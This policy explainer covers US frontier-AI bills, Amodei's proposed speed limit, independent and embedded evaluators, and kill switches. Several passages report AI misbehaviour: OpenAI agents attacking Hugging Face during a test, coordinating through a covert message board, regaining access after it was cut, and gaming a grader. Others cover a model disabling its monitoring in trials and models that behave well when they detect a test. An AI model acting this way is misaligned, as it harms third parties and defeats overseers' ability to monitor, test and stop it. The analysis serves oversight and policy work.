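President Trump still opposed regulation in mid-September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). His administration nevertheless already decides when some models come out. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) recounts that the administration spent months dismissing the national-security risks of AI, then changed its approach markedly after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. That summer, it held back models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

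Intervention of this kind is fast, but companies cannot tell in advance what they must prove, and the president can abandon it at any time. In June, Amodei argued that Trump's executive order on AI should go further and make testing mandatory for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). The White House has since moved some way towards outside checks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

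### Three bills in Congress

Each of the three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The oldest, the FRONTIER Act, had three Republicans and two Democrats among its sponsors in July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has since revised it, but her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the new version. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors released a draft on 2 December, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

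The table follows the account by Hashim and colleagues, except where it mentions FRONTIER's July version. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's body for AI testing.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The government finds a model dangerous | A company wants to release an advanced model | A model misses government safety standards or seems unacceptably dangerous |
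| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who decides | The new Commerce regulator | The new Commerce regulator | The Commerce Secretary; CAISI sets limits on growth |
| What the government can block | Dangerous models; in the July version, their development as well as their use | Release of any advanced model without approval | Release, growth above a set rate and, in effect, fully automated AI research |
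| State law | Stronger state laws remain | Stronger state laws remain | Stronger state laws remain |
| Start | The July version gave the regulator 180 days to write the main rules | Once the new regulator can approve models | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

FRONTIER is the least demanding of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Developers would face outside evaluation but would not have to pass a fixed federal test. The July version defined an incident more broadly than the state laws do. It counted loss of control even if nobody was hurt, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026).

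MONITOR would introduce licensing. Licensing differs most from a power to block models when the evidence is unclear. Suppose companies finish 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. Tests identify six of the dangerous models and show that 72 of the 90 safe ones are safe. The results for the other 22 are inconclusive, and four of those are dangerous. All 22 go on sale if the government has to prove danger before it can block a model, but they all wait if a company has to prove safety to get a license. Licensing therefore stops four more dangerous models but also delays 18 safe ones. That trade-off is worthwhile if a dangerous model could kill thousands of people, but not if the worst it could do is give some customers bad advice.

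Requiring approval before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came mostly from an unreleased model. SAFE's evaluators would test models earlier, before a company's own staff could use them. Even that might have been too late to stop the July attack, which the agents carried out during a test. The regulator would therefore need rules for how companies run their tests, as well as for what they do with the results.

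SAFE would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against outsiders. Hugging Face could then have sought compensation from OpenAI without showing that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack. Liability would give companies a reason to secure their tests even against dangers the regulator had not foreseen.

Only SAFE would let the government impose a slowdown. CAISI could require a company to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or limit what goes into developing its models, such as training compute. It could also require "meaningful human oversight" of the work, which would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. To limit growth in capabilities, CAISI would have to choose a way to measure them, and companies would have reason to push for a measure that missed their main advances.

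Most of these powers would take effect 18 months after the bill became law. By then, companies working at the pace METR found at Anthropic would have made as much progress as they used to make in three years. During those 18 months, the government could use only its emergency power. One sponsor, Sara Jacobs, described this as authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" in her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). That would suit a model that was attacking computers today, but hardly one that was dangerous because of what it might help build next year.

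In September, senators unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A narrower bill would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*).

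### The fight over state law

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, though earlier federal proposals generally would have. Trahan and Obernolte's first draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden many of them. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought overriding state laws made it worse than no law at all. According to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), FRONTIER's July version would have overridden only new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. In September, Senate negotiators again combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

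Companies have good reason to want one set of rules instead of fifty. But a federal override would remove the state duties as soon as it took effect, while a new federal regulator might need a year or more to write rules and hire staff. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal rules were working. Jacobs instead calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could keep adding protections.

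### Amodei's speed limit

On 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for a federal law. The first three would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and auditing, and accept embedded evaluators. The fourth is a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the fifth concerns the overall pace of frontier AI development. The government could block risky training. A company that built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

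The wait would cost less time than its length suggests, because the company could go on working with its older model. Suppose the new model makes research *k* times as fast as the old one. In a wait of *w* days, the staff would still get through what would have taken *w*/*k* days with the new model. As long as the project lasts longer than the wait, the delay is

D = *w*(1 − 1/*k*)

| Research speed with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
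|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times the old speed | 2 days lost | 10 days lost | 15 days lost |
| 2 times | 7 days lost | 30 days lost | 45 days lost |
| 10 times | 13 days lost | 54 days lost | 81 days lost |

The rule would therefore delay research only slightly when a new model barely speeds it up, but by almost the full wait when the model transforms it. This is a strength, because safety researchers most need extra time after a large jump.

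A company could try to avoid the wait by advancing in small steps. If the law applied only to models at least 30% more capable than their predecessors, three steps of 25% would nearly double capability without triggering it. The law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had gone through a wait.

Anthropic has adopted a weaker version for itself. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next, and it has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). The delay is also the main news in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). If a new model doubles the speed of research, the 14-day wait sets Anthropic back a week. A company whose rivals don't wait has an obvious reason to keep its own wait short, but the gap between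 14 days and 60 to 90 days shows how much Amodei's plan depends on a law.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks even the proposed law would be far too weak. Lifland argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small will take many years, not an extra year or two, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than the time needed. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. If China refused, Lifland would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

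Amodei replies in advance that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that careful work will make AI turn out well. The complaint matters for the law because a wait of two or three months is enough only if researchers can find and fix the important faults in that time.

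### Anthropic's own bill

Six weeks before Amodei's essay, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

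The figures in Anthropic's draft resemble those in California's SB 53, which determine the risks a company must plan for. A high threshold limits paperwork under SB 53, but under Anthropic's draft it would limit which models the government may stop. The word "imminent" narrows that power further, because a model that is likely to help build a dangerous successor may pose no immediate threat.

Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who hoped for more work from the same company would still have reason to be lenient. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of the listed kinds would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The government would then have to prove the danger in court before it could block the model, as The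 Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release. That is plausible, since the administration held back Anthropic's models in the summer without proving in court that dozens of people were about to die. Hashim also feared that passing a weak law would use up Congress's willingness to pass a strong one.

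Anthropic defended the October draft as "sensible policies" that it had advocated openly since June. But Quartz (2026) reported that in June the company wanted state rules to stay unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its own proposal. The October draft would have overridden some of those rules. Anthropic conceded to The Next Web that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Amodei's November plan is considerably stronger than the draft, particularly on training and on the use of AI to build AI. Lawmakers should ask Anthropic for a revised bill to find out which of the two it supports.

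### One model under each set of rules

Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 March. In February, an outside tester finds that the model switched off its monitoring software in three of 100 trials. The company considers this a flaw it can fix later. It wants to keep the release date and, in the meantime, have the model work on its successor. Assume each law or proposal is fully in force.

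*Under California's law*, the company checks the result against its own published plan. If the plan allows the release, the company publishes its report and proceeds on 1 March. If the plan forbids it, the company can change the plan first, or release anyway and risk a penalty. New York's rules lead to much the same outcome.

Under the EU's AI Act, the company must assess and reduce the risk before it offers the model in Europe. If it releases the model without doing so, the Commission can investigate, require changes and finally order the model off the European market, though American customers keep their access throughout.

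Under the FRONTIER Act, an independent organisation evaluates the model, but the model has not failed any binding federal standard. The regulator must decide whether three failures in 100 make the model dangerous enough to block. If the regulator has not acted by 1 March, the company can release it.

*Under the MONITOR Act*, the company applies for approval, and the regulator can refuse or ask for more evidence. The model stays off the market if the regulator has not approved it by 1 March. The company can fix the model and apply again. In the meantime, it can probably keep using the model for research, unless the regulator considers the model dangerous enough to block altogether.

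*Under the SAFE AI Act*, government evaluators inside the company test the model before its staff start using it, so they may find the problem before the outside tester does. If the model doesn't meet the government's standards, the Commerce Secretary can block its release. CAISI can also require human oversight of any research the model does, or limit how much more capable its successor can be.

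*Under Anthropic's October draft*, the evaluator asks whether more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, are imminent. Three failures in a laboratory probably don't meet that test, so the company releases the model on 1 March. A government lawyer could argue that, at the same failure rate, the model would evade monitoring 30,000 times a day if customers gave it a million tasks a day, but would still have to persuade a judge that some of those failures were about to cause a catastrophe.

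Under Amodei's November plan, embedded evaluators would know the test result and could report it. If the model was much stronger than its predecessor, the company could not use it to work on its successor for 60 to 90 days, regardless of the test result. The government could also block training it considered too risky.

Therefore, only the SAFE AI Act and Amodei's plan would create a specific obstacle to the company's intended internal use of the model. Internal use matters most for the speed of AI development.

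### When could a law take effect?

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. The sponsors of all three bills will almost certainly have to start again in the new Congress, which Democrats will control, according to Hashim and colleagues. Schiff will then be in a stronger position to get a vote. He complained in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress had failed to regulate social media.

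Trump could still veto the result. If every member voted, an override would take 290 of 435 votes in the House and 67 of 100 in the Senate, so supporters would need many Republicans. SAFE is currently the only one of the three bills with a formal Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. If Trump signed it on 1 July 2027, most of its measures would start on 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before his term ends. Congress could shorten the 18-month wait, or give the government its powers over automated research at the same time as its emergency powers.

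## What can independent testing show about a model's safety?

All three bills in Congress assume that people outside an AI company can tell whether its models are dangerous. In September, the Stanford panelists recommended several measures, including *independent evaluation*, the testing of a model by people who do not work for its developer. Stanford HAI's article on their discussion argues for strengthening it. Outside testers can find faults that a developer missed or preferred not to report. Showing that a model has no dangerous faults is much harder, and how close testers can get depends on what the company lets them see.

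### Testing without permission

Anyone can test a released model by using it, but a researcher who does so may lose their account. To find out whether a model will explain how to make a poison, someone has to ask it, and companies' terms of use generally forbid such requests. In 2024 Shayne Longpre, Stanford panelist Diyi Yang and colleagues described this problem in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) They asked AI companies to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not suspend their accounts for such work, and an independent body such as a university could vouch for the researchers.

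Stanford HAI returned to the subject in February 2025 with *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief by Kevin Klyman, Longpre and four colleagues. It examines the barriers to independent evaluation and again proposes safe harbors. The 2024 proposal protects only people who follow rules on disclosure, because criminals might otherwise pose as researchers.

A safe harbor would make testing less risky for outsiders, but it would not give them access to more models. No outsider could have used the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had never released it.

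### What each kind of access reveals

Companies already give some outsiders more access than the public gets. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5, these teams tested how well the model could work alone for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory experiments and attack computers.

Testing just before release has three weaknesses, according to *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) by Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers. A misaligned model can do harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And the model may notice it is being tested. Apollo points out that no test of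 a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development.

An evaluator can instead review a company's own safety case. In May, METR reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report, using some non-public material, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Reviewers can find gaps in an argument this way, but they may never learn of facts the company left out.

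For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited chains of thought. They also shared confidential information on how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved what METR could disclose publicly.

The table compares these kinds of access with that of the *embedded evaluators* whom Amodei proposed.

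| Access | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | Faults in the product that customers have | Unreleased models, and anything the company's filters block |
| Early version before release | Dangerous abilities, while the company can still delay the model | Harm during training and internal use |
| Review of documents | Weak reasoning and missing evidence | Facts the company did not write down or share |
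| Internal models and confidential information | Abilities and habits of models the public has never seen | Whatever changes after the evaluators leave |
| Embedded work | How training shaped a model, how staff use it, and whether the company keeps its promises | Whatever the company keeps out of the agreement |

### No failures in 300 runs

Even with full access to a model, a tester can try only a small number of the situations it will meet. If the model fails in a share *p* of its runs, independently each time, the chance that *n* test runs all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find how high the failure rate could be after a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

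(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 runs without a failure, *p* is 0.99%, or about 1%. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound because, if the true failure rate were any higher, fewer than one in 20 such tests would end without a failure. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is close to 3/*n* when the number of runs, *n*, is large.

A rate of 1% sounds low, but popular models run constantly:

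| Test runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

A tester who sees no failures in 300 runs cannot rule out a failure rate of 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures a day for a model run a million times a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. A model that fails once in 1,000 runs would pass the same test 74% of the time, then fail about 1,000 times a day in use. Society can tolerate 1,000 bad restaurant recommendations a day but not 1,000 attacks on hospitals' computers, so whether that rate is acceptable depends on what the failure is.

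More runs would help, but somebody has to check them. Greenblatt reports that METR and Redwood Research used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to investigate the July incident. The inquiry covered about 1,300 agents' records, at roughly $300 a record. At that price, checking three million records would cost more than $900 million. Most runs are much shorter and cheaper to check, but agents have the most opportunity to do harm in the long ones. Checkers also make mistakes. If they notice only half of the failures, 300 apparently clean runs give an upper bound of 2% on the failure rate instead of 1%.

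The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble real use. A customer who wants a model to fail can keep trying, and at a failure rate of 1%, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of causing at least one failure. The formula also doesn't hold for agents that can reach one another, as they did in July, because their failures are not independent.

### When a model suspects a test

Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Krywko reported in September, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that the models adapted their behaviour, though the effects were small on average. Models that took the user for an employee of an AI company generally reasoned longer and more critically, and gave more guarded answers. The written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised the person,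 but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that in newer models this is "actually no longer visible".

A large effect of this kind would ruin the statistics. Imagine a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and otherwise fails in a share *r* of its runs. If it suspects a test in a share *s* of the test runs, testers will see failures at a rate of only (1 − *s*)*r*. After 300 clean runs they can say that this product is below about 1%, which means that

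*r* < 1% / (1 − *s*)

If the model recognises 90% of the tests, its failure rate in real use could be as high as 10%. If it recognises 99%, the limit rises to about 100%, so the tests rule out nothing. Extra runs don't help if the model recognises every test. Testers could correct for the share of tests it recognises if they knew that share, but they can't estimate it from the model's written reasoning once that reasoning no longer mentions being tested.

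An OpenAI researcher with more than fifteen years in AI thinks the debate over slowing down has overlooked the problem of models that behave well because they detect a test. *Personal Statement on AI Risk* predicts that developers will build traps in which a model seems to gain new freedom, and that the model will detect the trap and behave. It also predicts that alignment scores will rise like those on every other benchmark, and that people will increasingly believe everything is fine. The researcher suspects that current models may already be the most capable ones whose good behaviour in a test means anything. If so, a slowdown would help less than its supporters expect, because safety researchers would spend the extra time on experiments from which they learn almost nothing new.

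This prediction is hard to refute because both good and bad behaviour in a test would fit it. But it applies mainly to tests that a model passes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that somebody would grade them, and they misbehaved because they were trying to satisfy the grader. A failed test is still strong evidence of a fault, and OpenAI had enough such evidence to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Tests therefore give better grounds for holding a model back than for declaring it safe.

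Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Records of real use would provide such samples. Steinhardt objects that random samples of real use do not let anyone anticipate new problems. That is a serious drawback if the first failure could be catastrophic, but auditors could still use the samples to check whether a model behaves as well in real use as it did in its tests.

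In December, the UK AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee and that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading the models' reasoning.

### Looking at how a company made the model

Evaluators who cannot trust a model's behaviour in a test can look for evidence the model does not control, such as how its developer trained it. This is the best argument for embedding evaluators at the developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists four organisations that will do such work: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

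Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company. Its assessment covers four claims, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes from the announcement:

1. Training did not give the models a reason to subvert their developers' control.
2. Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
3. The models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
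4. If a model did reason its way towards it, OpenAI would be able to detect that reasoning.

The claims support one another. A model that recognises tests could make the second claim look true even if it is false, but Apollo can check the first claim against training data and records. The third depends heavily on the fourth, because a company that cannot detect subversion will find none in its logs even if it occurred.

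METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It can examine versions of the model saved at different stages of training, so it may be able to tell when a misbehaviour began. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In principle, this could reveal a hidden goal even in a model that behaved perfectly, but OpenAI wants Goodfire's findings mainly for its own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work.

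### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research's inquiry after the July incident had narrower terms than any of these arrangements. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. They planned to spend two days at its offices but spent six, because the first sets of data had gaps and OpenAI invited them back twice. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis.

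The agreement limited them to seven questions about which models took part, what they did, how they reasoned, and whether they cooperated and hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded several questions that matter at least as much for safety:

- How had the behaviour arisen in training, and how could OpenAI correct it?
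- Did it belong to a wider pattern of incidents?
- Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances?
- Were OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies any good?

The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers but could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said was not available to its own researchers either. They also had to request data rather than retrieve it themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and did remove some details of how it had trained and used the model. The investigators could say when a removal was important to their conclusions.

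They also had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. The analysis contained errors that they did not notice for some time. They saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have caught a lie.

For a full investigation, METR wants outsiders to be able to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder. Ideally, they could also see how a model behaves when the developer trains it without parts of that data. Investigators in the July inquiry had records and interviews, but no access to the main model or its training data. They could reconstruct what the agents did in great detail, but could not establish why OpenAI's training had produced agents that would do it.

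### From pledge to pilot

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Huamani reported that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops under Amodei's proposal.

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic wants evaluators to see that information and publish their reasoned conclusions. The evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic began this work with a team from METR on 15 October. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

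*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR's six-member team at Anthropic can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. The company can still require the team to remove some sensitive information. Anthropic required extensive removals from METR's assessment of its acceleration, but METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say that much of the support for them was missing. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argues that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. When a company removes a test's details, others can't repeat it.

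OpenAI moved more slowly. In September it published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, and asked for time to fix what they found before they published it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The pilots it announced in November have different terms:

| Organisation | Subject | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI | Six people for four months; two public reports |
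| METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, is planned | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

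Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant each request for more access. Transluce accepts no payment, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will test at least one internal-only model but will report publicly only on released ones. The July attack came mostly from an internal-only model, so Transluce could find the same fault in a similar model but be unable to publish it. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, the only outside check on what Transluce finds in unreleased models.

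Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers would know that something was missing but not whether it was trivial or alarming.

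In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, criticised the restrictions on talking to staff and said that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to interview them. She values interviews because employees "tell you what you're missing". If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Nobody in the programme can read OpenAI's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

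Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is running the programme voluntarily and with credible partners, but concludes that it does not fulfil Altman's pledge. OpenAI did not mention the pledge. It presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The pilots could still grow into what Altman promised. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment and deeper access in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

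### Who can send the evaluators home?

Chiodo believes auditors need access to people more than to documents, since an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none. But he also fears that auditors embedded in a company, who have a desk in the office and go to staff drinks on Fridays, will become too friendly with employees to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Rotating the evaluators would also help, but they would leave just as they had learned how the company works.

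Gyges (2026) is more critical, and answers the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with "No." METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the legal standard of independence for accountants. METR also has too few people, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank cannot dismiss supervisors whose findings it dislikes.

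METR's record is some evidence against the first charge. METR rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's February report, and later found that Anthropic's public figures understated how fast the company was moving. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because it would hold even if no evaluator could be corrupted. OpenAI set the limits of the July inquiry and could have refused to hold one.

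The remedy would be investigators with the legal power to enter a company, demand its records and question its staff, whether or not the company agrees. They would need expertise that governments often lack. Elon Musk doubts that officials without deep technical understanding could judge whether a model is fit for release. But a law could give these powers to specialists, much as governments send trained engineers to investigate air crashes. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that embedding evaluators "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions, which is another reason to let a regulator act on them.

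### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The limits on talking to evaluators had become a public dispute before OpenAI announced its pilots. On 9 October the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It insisted that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

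The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way Korbak communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher may have good reason to talk to an evaluator and still share something that company policy forbids. Outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the three shared and what OpenAI had allowed them to share.

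Whoever is right, an employee who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs, at least one of them in a dispute over contact with METR, has reason to say less to the next evaluator. OpenAI's list of approved employees gives some staff a safe way to talk, but the company decides who is on it. Employees would be better protected if a law or the agreement with each evaluator guaranteed that anyone at the company could discuss safety with the evaluators in confidence without risking their job.

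## Would a kill switch make advanced AI safe?

An evaluator who finds a dangerous fault can only warn people. Someone else has to stop the model, and Stanford HAI asked whether a kill switch could do that. President Trump has said that people will always have "a little gear" to stop a robot they don't like, but Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, which quotes him, says there is no single plug to pull because powerful AI systems run on many computers at once. A switch can stop a system only if its operator has noticed the danger and controls the computers involved, and it cannot undo harm already done.

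### Four things to switch off

People use "kill switch" for at least four different measures:

| Measure | Who can take it | What else stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| End one run | The company or customer running the agent | Only that task | Every other agent |
| Withdraw an agent's access | Whoever issued its passwords and accounts | Other programs that share them | The agent itself, and any access it has from other sources |
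| Shut a data centre | The owner, or a government that can give the owner orders | All other work done there | Copies of the model in other places |
| Recall a model | The developer, if nobody else has a copy | Every customer's use of the model | Downloaded or stolen copies |

Companies can already buy the first two. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's whole account. The product then blocks the passwords and permissions the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order holds "even if the agent tries to evade it". That is plausible for access the customer controls, but a customer cannot cancel someone else's account.

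Shutting down a data centre is a crude way to stop an AI system, since the same building may also be running a hospital's records and a bank's payments. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed building the control into the chips. Each chip would need a valid licence to operate, and the issuer could stop the chip by refusing to renew its licence. If licences lasted a week, a chip could keep running for up to seven days after the decision to stop it. Axios reports that the think tank believes existing versions need better protection against sophisticated attacks, and that countries would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in all cutting-edge AI chips.

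The US government forced a recall in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models late that evening, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. It cut off all customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

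The recall took effect the same day, which shows that a government can quickly stop public use of a model. But the order was about foreigners, and Americans lost access too because Anthropic had no narrower way to be sure of complying.

Anthropic could recall its models because customers used them through its service and had no copies. A downloaded open-weight model runs on its owner's computer without any contact with the developer. The developer can stop new downloads from its own website, but this doesn't affect existing copies. A government could order cloud companies not to run the model, but anyone with enough chips could still use it.

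### Eleven days in July

Throughout the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI controlled the computers its agents were running on and could have stopped the agents at any time. It didn't stop them sooner because it didn't know what they were doing.

OpenAI had even withdrawn the agents' access once. By 8 July, while rebuilding the service they had used as a message board, it had cancelled their credentials and tightened its controls, but they regained internet access the same day. OpenAI had been repairing an outage and a security flaw, and the people in charge did not yet understand that agents were cooperating through the service. OpenAI began to stop the runs only after an alert exposed the attack on 19 July.

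If stopping them took 30 minutes, a switch ten times as fast would have saved 27 minutes, while a monitor that raised the alarm ten times as fast would have saved almost ten days.

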